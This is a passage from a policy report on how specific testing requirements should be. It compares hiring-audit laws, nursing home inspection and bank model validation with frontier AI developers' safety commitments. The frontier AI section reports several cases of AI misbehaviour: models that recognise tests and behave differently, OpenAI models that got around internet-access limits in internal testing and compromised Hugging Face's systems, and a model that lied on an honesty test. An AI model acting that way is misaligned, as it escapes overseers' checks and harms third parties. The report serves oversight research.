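New York has the most specific testing duty in force and the lowest measured uptake. This is strong evidence that a precise test is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence that precision makes no difference, because nobody knows how many employers the law covered, and a vague duty under the same passive enforcement might have produced no audits at all. The simple cost model also predicts little testing under either wording when checks are rare.

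The federal inventories are clearer evidence for the same conclusion, because agencies did not need to choose a metric, obtain sensitive data or interpret a contested word, and nearly half still published nothing. Later, when agencies faced a deadline after which they would have to switch systems off, they at least applied for more time. This suggests that binding force explains the change, though OMB also began paying closer attention at the same time.

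Colorado's experience is harder to interpret. The state made governance and yearly reporting mandatory for insurers well before it could settle on a test, so regulators may find it easier to strengthen verification than to make testing requirements more specific. Insurers were free to choose their own tests, and only the state's Division of Insurance can say whether they chose good ones. The NAIC has taken a similar approach with less legal force.

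In three of the cases, the organisation that would have to do the testing also decides whether the testing duty or question applies. A New York employer judges how much weight its recruiters give a score, a federal agency judges whether a system is high-impact, and an insurer judges which of its models are high-risk. Even a precisely defined test can lose most of its effect at this earlier step. Agencies and insurers at least leave a record that someone else can question. New York could get the same benefit by requiring a signed statement, as Colorado does. Under that rule, each of the 373 employers with no published audit would have had to declare in writing that it used no covered tool.

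## When have principles led firms to act?

New York's detailed audit rule led few employers to publish an audit, but some much vaguer expectations have worked well. In the best-studied case, Australian nursing home inspectors with 31 broad standards seem to have judged homes more consistently than American inspectors with hundreds of detailed rules. If inspectors can agree on whether a home respects its residents' dignity, vague wording does not necessarily leave firms unsure what the law requires.

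### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

Australia introduced its 31 standards in 1987, after a series of scandals. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated wording broad enough for all of them to accept. The standards included a homelike environment and respect by staff for residents' dignity. US regulators had responded to complaints about vague standards by splitting them into narrower ones, and by 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. States added their own, so most inspectors had over a thousand regulations to check.

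Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, admit they first found the Australian nursing home standards embarrassing and assumed nobody could rate them reliably. Their team tested this on a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, of which only one refused to take part. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the government team each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They then compared ratings and discussed their disagreements, and could change their ratings again after hearing the home's response.

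The nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes before they conferred and 94 per cent afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores, each the sum of 31 ratings, was 0.93 before conferring and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three American studies of inspections under the detailed rules found much less agreement.

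| Where | How the researchers compared inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Independent nurse and official team in about 50 homes at the same time | 0.93 reliability for total scores |
| Wisconsin | Federal team visited 20 homes about a month after the state team | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 violations found |
| New York and Massachusetts | Two teams in 13 homes at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the violations found |
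| Tennessee | Second team visited 21 homes a day after the first | Second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the American studies used a harsher measure. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, five of them the same. The second team cited only 25 per cent of the first team's violations, as in Tennessee. But the teams agreed on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent, which is better than the Australians' first ratings on "homelike environment". Timing also matters, since the best American result came from the study in which both teams were in the home together, as they were in Australia.

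Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their claim about the two countries "may simply not be true", but they have good evidence that the Australian raters did not agree only because most homes passed. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. The researchers also watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States, which gave them a plausible explanation for the difference between the countries.

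### Why the Australian inspectors agreed

An American inspector could not consider a thousand regulations in one visit. Teams typically noticed a problem, searched for a regulation to cite, and marked the remaining regulations as met without discussing them. One team passed a home on every dietary standard because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same standards.

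Managers could also game detailed instructions. If inspectors counted the residents at each activity session, managers could wheel in people who were asleep. One American administrator told the researchers that a home could fool most inspectors with "paper compliance". A firm does much the same when it cites an AI committee in place of a test.

An Australian team of inspectors had only 31 standards to rate, few enough to discuss one by one. The inspectors listed the good and bad evidence on each, went back for anything they had missed, and then explained their ratings to the home's managers. They settled the meaning of a vague word by asking what it meant to the residents. For example, inspectors can agree on whether a home's residents like the food, even though they may never agree on what nice food is.

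Braithwaite and Braithwaite credit this dialogue for the consistent ratings. Most of the agreement existed before the nurse and the team compared notes, so the important conversations must have happened earlier, during training and with residents, staff and colleagues.

Managers seem to have understood the standards as well. The researchers asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own homes soon after an inspection, and their ratings matched the inspectors' 92 per cent of the time on average. Some may have been repeating what the inspectors had just told them. But 93 per cent of the country's directors had attended a course on the standards, which probably clarified the requirements more than longer wording would have.

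*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* examined what predicted nursing homes' compliance with regulation. It found partial support for the idea that managers comply more when violations are likely to be detected, but none for the idea that they respond to the likelihood or severity of punishment. Detection may have mattered because managers cared about their professional reputation, or just disliked having to explain a failure to an inspector. The regulator had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the result may not hold where fines are large.

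The Australian system was worse at finding problems that required measurement. American inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines and count the mistakes, and they often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors had no such procedure and consistently missed these errors. The medicine count is the part of the study most like an AI test, and the prescriptive American system did better on it. Inspectors can find out whether residents feel respected by talking to them, but they would have to measure a credit model's errors to discover that it wrongly rejects twice as many women as men. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recommended that Australia adopt the American practice of systematically observing treatments.

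Australia's later record is also a reason for caution. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reports that by 2019, when the country had replaced the 31 standards, inspectors had found that 45 of the 72 homes run by its largest provider failed health and safety standards. Inspectors could evidently still recognise a bad home, but the company had not kept its homes up to standard. An article from SmartCompany blames failures in Australian financial supervision on responsive regulation, an approach John Braithwaite helped to popularise, in which regulators begin with persuasion and turn to punishment if it fails. Firms have little reason to respond to persuasion if regulators never punish them.

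### Model validation in banks

Banking is closer to the AI case because its regulators asked for tests. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They wanted banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and compare predictions with what later happened. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year but set no metric or pass mark. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed.

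Large American banks built departments to validate their models. Although SR 11-7 was not a law, examiners were in regular contact with these banks and could ask for a model's validation report. The Federal Reserve also ran annual stress tests, and for several years it could reject a bank's dividend plans if it distrusted the analysis behind them, as it did with Citigroup in 2014. A bank without a validation report risked such a rejection. Banks also lose money on bad models, so some would have tested them anyway.

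The quality of the testing is much harder to establish. American examiners' findings are confidential, and the agencies have not published how many models banks validated or how many failed. A validation department can also approve a bad model. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio, and the bank's estimate of that risk roughly halved. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion.

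On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but it is looser in several ways:

- It drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation vary with the model.
- It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".
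- It states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism".

The last point changes less than it seems to, because the agencies had adopted the same general policy on guidance in 2021. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. But bank staff who want to delay a release until validation is complete now have a weaker document to cite. If banks cut their validation teams over the next few years, that would suggest pressure from examiners had kept the teams in place. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

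In Britain, the PRA's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It sets out five principles, including independent validation. The PRA's observations from October 2025 are the best public evidence of how banks responded. Banks were monitoring their AI models, though less often than the PRA wanted, so the principles probably led to some real checking.

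### Northern Rock and New Zealand's leaking homes

The FSA's principles required every firm to have adequate financial resources. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it ran short of cash and its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal auditors later found that FSA supervisors had held few meetings with the bank, kept poor records of those meetings, and had not set a programme for reducing the bank's risks.

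A lack of detailed rules did not cause the bank's trouble. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of its own models under the long, technical Basel capital rules, and the bank soon announced a higher dividend. The principle covered the danger better than the rules did, but supervisors did not press the bank on how it would pay its debts if the markets closed. After the crisis the FSA introduced detailed liquidity rules and supervised banks more intensively. It also kept its principles, most of which survive in the FCA's handbook.

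New Zealand's failure had more to do with the expectation itself. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local bylaws with a national code that described how a building should perform. Walls and roofs had to provide adequate resistance to outside moisture, but builders could choose how. Many houses built over the following decade combined plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, couldn't dry out, and rotted the frames. A 2009 estimate for the government put the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11 billion.

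Local councils or private certifiers had approved these houses, often without good evidence that the designs would stay dry for decades. A leak could take years to appear, and by then the builder's company might no longer exist. Vague wording was partly to blame, but by the late 1990s one officially accepted way of meeting the code also allowed untreated timber. The government later required treated timber in most framing, licensed builders and tightened control of the bodies that approve their work.

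### What the successes shared

| Case | Who checked | Evidence they examined | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian nursing homes | Inspectors, in person | Residents' accounts, staff explanations, records | Managers heard the reasons and faced follow-up visits |
| American bank models | Examiners in regular contact with the bank | Inventories and validation reports | Banks had to respond, and could have their dividend plans rejected |
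| Northern Rock | Supervisors who seldom met the bank | Little on how it would survive a market freeze | No programme for reducing its risks |
| New Zealand homes | Councils and private certifiers | Plans and building work, with little proof of durability | Often nothing until the house leaked |

In both successes, someone from outside the organisation repeatedly came back to ask for evidence and expected an answer. The organisations also had staff who could turn a broad aim into daily practice: directors of nursing who had taken the course, and bank statisticians who knew how to test a forecast. New Zealand's many official approvals show that checks are not enough if the checker accepts weak evidence. These are only four cases, and other differences between them could matter as much.

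This kind of checking takes time. An Australian inspection took two or three people an average of 6.5 hours, in homes with a median of only 38 beds. At that rate, a team of three would need 7,800 working hours to examine every model at a bank with 400, which is nearly a year's work for five inspectors. Examining ten models would take 195 hours. A regulator that relies on principles therefore has to choose a sample, and a bank that can't predict which models the regulator will pick has a reason to test them all.

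### AI in British finance

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm caused by AI. It also called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system and for the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight.

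Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the criticism in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she cites SS1/23, the PRA's roundtables with firms, and its decision to make AI a supervisory priority for the year. On stress tests, the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its broader programme. This is good evidence of dialogue, one of the factors in the Australian success. But the letter gives no figures for how many banks validate their AI models or what the validators find, so it does not dispel the suspicion that firms talk about testing more than they do it.

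BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* reports that the FCA had told the Committee it would keep its approach technology-neutral and based on principles. After the Committee's report, the FCA promised firms more guidance. Its review of AI in retail finance, the Mills Review, followed in July. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that firms need to validate a model at release and also track drift and unusual results while it is in use. That narrows down when to test, but each firm still decides what to measure and how much drift is too much.

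The industry was divided over how much more detail it wanted. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reported that the trade body's members wanted clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a problem.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in consumer protection (including vulnerable customers), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary republished as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. The summary's key points include no required test, metric or threshold. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains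 that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The examples therefore probably do not make the FCA's principles specific about testing. They can still help a firm that does not know where to start, and they identify weaknesses that a supervisor may ask about. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the FCA's findings. A firm that reads about monitoring gaps knows it should monitor its models, but may still not know whether a monthly accuracy check is enough.

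Supervision could supply some of the missing detail, as it did for American banks. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) warns of enforcement against firms that can't produce evidence of testing or validation for AI they bought. If FCA supervisors regularly ask for that evidence, firms will learn what satisfies them. But the FCA oversees tens of thousands of firms and can't work as closely with each one as examiners do with a large bank. Most will have to rely on what the FCA publishes. Since November, that has included *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page on AI agents addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

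For those firms, one fully worked example could be more useful than several general ones. The FCA could describe how a lender tested a credit model for bias, including which groups it compared, what data and metric it used, what gap it found, and why it decided to release, change or withdraw the model. Other lenders could use a different method, but a supervisor could then ask why it was at least as good.

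## Do frontier AI developers carry out the testing they promise?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have more testing expertise than almost any lender or insurer. The leading ones run many safety tests and publish long reports about them. It is harder to tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them early enough to affect a release, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

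### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies to internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It lists five areas that need "significant attention":

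- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Companies also promised to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

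The red-teaming commitment is near level 2 on the scale of wordings for lenders. It names an activity and some risks, but it doesn't specify a test, an amount of effort or a result that should stop a release. The reporting commitment is more detailed about what a report should contain, but it sets no deadline, and a company may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, points out that the commitments call for some outside oversight but don't specify who will audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

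It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. The July text applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If OpenAI has the best model on the market, a rival could release a slightly weaker one and argue that it owed no report. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closes that gap by comparing a new model with the company's own most advanced model. Neither version defines "overall more powerful", and a small model that specialises in hacking could be dangerous yet fall outside both versions.

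The next major set of promises came in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set capability level. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, signatories must define thresholds for "intolerable" risks and must not develop or deploy models that exceed them.

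The Seoul commitments set what Coglianese and Lazer would call a management-based expectation, in which each company writes its own rules and then follows them. A company could write very specific rules, or it could define "intolerable" risk so loosely that no model would ever meet the definition. Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, so a company can keep that promise by saying that outsiders play no part.

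There was already reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. At a summit before the one in Seoul, four large developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

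### Grading companies on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company conducts external red-teaming, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

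Companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent, while Apple met 13 per cent. The table shows the average for each commitment, alongside a rough assessment of how specific the White House text is.

| Commitment | Specificity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | High: names techniques, covered content and exemptions | 92% |
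| Publish reports on models | Fairly high: lists the contents, but no deadline | 64% |
| Research societal risks | Low: includes "advancing privacy, protecting children" | 55% |
| Share information on risks | Medium: join a forum, share with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | Medium: lists risks, but no tests or pass marks | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | Low | 35% |
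| Reward outsiders who report flaws | High: run a bounty, contest or prize | 34% |
| Secure model weights | Fairly high: limit access, detect insider threats | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues score Palantir in two different ways. If Palantir gets zero, the average score for securing weights falls to 17 per cent.

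Companies did not consistently do better on the more specific commitments. The labelling commitment has the highest score, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent, helped by an industry standard that many of them already followed. The commitment to reward outsiders for finding AI flaws is at least as specific, since a company either offers a bounty or doesn't, but eight companies scored zero on it.

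The comparison is also biased in favour of vague commitments, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company can meet a commitment to protect children in more ways than a commitment to establish a bounty. The same pattern appears within the red-teaming commitment, where seven companies showed evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every listed risk.

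The researchers' disagreements are better evidence that the wording is vague. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, while random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. Diver proposed this kind of test for whether a rule has a shared meaning, and the White House commitments do only moderately well on it.

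The reporting commitment asks companies to publish both their models' capabilities and their safety evaluations. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Incentives explain this gap better than the commitment's wording does, because capabilities help to sell a model. The health insurers similarly had documentation on accuracy more often than on unfair discrimination.

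### Testing that nobody can see

All these scores measure what companies disclosed, so a developer that described a two-day red-teaming exercise could outscore one that spent 10,000 hours attacking its model and published nothing. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI scored for external but not internal red-teaming. This probably reflects what the three companies chose to publish, since it would be odd for a company to invite outsiders to attack its models and never try it with its own staff.

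Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that companies promised public disclosure only in the reporting commitment. The White House text is a little stricter, because companies also agree in the red-teaming commitment to disclose "their red-teaming and safety procedures" in their transparency reports. A developer that says nothing about red-teaming a model covered by the commitments has therefore broken part of its promise, even if it did the testing. Silence about how it secures model weights is easier to defend, since too much detail could help a thief.

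Several signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not frontier developers, and they lower the average. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, average 67 per cent on red-teaming, compared with 17 per cent for the other ten companies. The evidence is also nearly two years old, and without a comparable score from before July 2023, it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything.

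### How good are the safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments moved attention from companies' conduct to the safety frameworks they write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 of these frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

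The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but comparing AI companies with nuclear plants only partly explains their low scores. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who reviews them, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

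The frameworks are particularly vague about how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some companies have also weakened their commitments in later versions without logging or explaining the changes.

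Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped develop the criteria. They graded only what each framework contains, so a company's grade doesn't change if it tests more than it promises or ignores its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they put in writing. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven independent experts to grade it. "Risk assessment" in the table covers the tests that companies and outsiders actually carry out.

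| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found documented testing programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies try to bring out a model's full abilities by testing versions without the usual refusals and by giving the model extra tools. The reviewers had almost nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

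Even the leading companies fell short in three ways. No company had run a human uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model's help, on the flagship model the index covered. Such trials measure the danger more directly than a set of questions can. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Companies also did little to examine the risks of using a new model internally before its release.

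The grades are experts' judgements, and the institute did not set fixed weights for the indicators. It could not verify what companies reported, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. One indicator, outside the risk-assessment grade, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. A company could refuse to endorse it and still test its models thoroughly. The framework grades also draw on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so they only partly corroborate the findings of Stelling and colleagues.

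The International AI Safety Report 2026 was guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and that few outsiders have assessed compliance. A press release for the report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still get misleading results.

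### What system cards leave out

Most public evidence of testing comes from system cards (also called model cards), the technical reports that developers publish about a model. A card may describe dozens of tests, but readers can't interpret the results without knowing how the developer ran them. Suppose a model completes a step in making a toxin on 30 per cent of its attempts. A developer that allows one attempt will report 30 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 97 per cent, because the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰).

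*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a list of details that a report on chemical and biological testing should include. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly on some test, so developers evidently can publish most of these details. The reports met fewer criteria on any single test. On its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, so a reader can't always compare two tests in the same document.

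All three models date from spring 2025, but a broader review suggests that documentation was still a problem in the summer of 2026. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of different versions. None publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that customers are using the model the company tested.

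This matters because developers change models after release, sometimes under the same name. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. A company can also change the hidden instructions or filters around a model without changing the model. Abraham and Bucknall say that nobody outside a company could tell if it secretly swapped in an untested model, though they do not claim that companies do this. Customers could run their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or might discourage it. One researcher did the scoring, and the other audited the evidence behind it.

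AI agents have even less safety documentation. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no data from third-party testing. Some of these products may run on models that have their own system cards, but testing the model alone may miss the risks of an agent that can open a browser and spend money.

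### Before or after release

Developers usually publish their own test results when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected 1,493 results that developers had reported on topics such as fairness and environmental impact. They reported 87 per cent of these at release and the rest later. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 were among the slower ones, appearing a year and a half after the model. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, so a strict deadline might make reports less thorough. These figures cover only results that developers eventually published, and a report on release day does not show whether the tests finished early enough for a bad result to delay the launch.

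Public release may also be the wrong deadline for testing, because developers often use a new model internally first, to write code or run experiments. In its survey response, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test that finished the day before public release would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI was the only company in the 2026 index to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so other companies may also deploy models internally before outside testing is finished.

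According to OpenAI's response, outside testers can also freely publish tests they run on a model after its release, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish work done before release. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the system card. It may have good reason to withhold material, such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, has published a full report of its own. But someone who reads only the system card can't tell what OpenAI left out.

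### Late reports and disputed promises

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had not published a model card by 9 April. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The report Google later published met at most five of STREAM's 19 applicable criteria for any test.

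Google probably ran the tests but reported them late. It had promised in 2023 to publish such reports, but the White House text set no date, so the company could say it was still keeping its promise. In the meantime, people used the model without being able to read the results.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was about what a test result required the company to do. It was the first model OpenAI rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that rating against a model that deceives its users or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, which could violate California's new law requiring developers to follow their published frameworks.

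OpenAI replied that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI has no definitive test for that ability. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, who concluded that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

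OpenAI had therefore tested the model, but the framework's vague wording still mattered because the company decided what it meant after seeing the results. OpenAI had also written the framework and run the tests itself, whereas an insurer unsure what "bias" means is interpreting its regulator's wording.

Precise wording did not prevent a similar dispute at xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the violation after another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, had pointed it out. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

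The number made the problem easy to spot, since anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. But xAI could dispute which models the rule covered, much as New York employers can decide that their hiring software falls outside the bias audit law. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it just enough to pass, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

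### When a company changes the promise

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the company had suitable safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases depending on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

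Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could have forced a very expensive pause. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but his account is rare public evidence that a developer can have a reason to hope its own tests find nothing, which firms seldom admit in surveys. Dropping the pause may make it easier for staff to report a dangerous capability honestly, but it also makes the company less likely to pause when they do.

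These cases are useful for showing where disputes arise. Google's critics complained about the date of a report, OpenAI's about what a result required, and xAI's about which models a limit covered. None of the three companies admitted to skipping its safety tests. The cases do not show how often developers break their promises, because Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which looks for violations, and nobody appears to have counted the releases in which a developer kept all its promises.

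### Compared with insurers and banks

Some American health insurers that used AI did not test their modelling data for bias at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test much more extensively. They employ people who invent new tests, and they have commercial reasons to learn what their models can do. Lack of skill, which practitioners in other industries often mention, is a poor explanation for most of their shortcomings, although some necessary tests, such as one for long-range autonomy, are not yet reliable.

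It is still unclear whether the developers with failing grades for risk assessment test at all. Some may test without publishing the results. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation. Chinese companies follow a mixture of binding rules and government guidance, which leads to different disclosure habits.

For the leading developers, the gap is more in what outsiders can do with the test results. Two developers that report on biological risk may have used different questions, tools and numbers of attempts, which could make their results harder to compare than two lenders' ratios of approval rates. A bank can also usually say which version of a credit model its validators examined, and a bank examiner can ask to see their report. Frontier developers mostly choose their own outside testers and sometimes pay them. METR carried out the first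 assessment from inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, only in March 2026.

Vagueness therefore affects frontier developers differently from a small lender that doesn't know which fairness metric to choose. A frontier developer usually knows how to test, and vague wording lets it decide after the test what the result obliges it to do. A developer could give up some of that freedom by publishing, before each test, the score that would delay a release and the models it applies to. xAI had published the score, but its wording left open to dispute which models the score covered.

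## How specific should testing expectations for frontier AI be?

A developer that publishes its own limit before a test, as xAI did, can still choose a lenient one. Governments could write the limits themselves, but officials usually know less about the models than the developers do. To get around this, Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments start with broad principles, watch closely how developers carry them out, and write more detailed rules as it becomes clear which tests work.

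### Principles first, rules later

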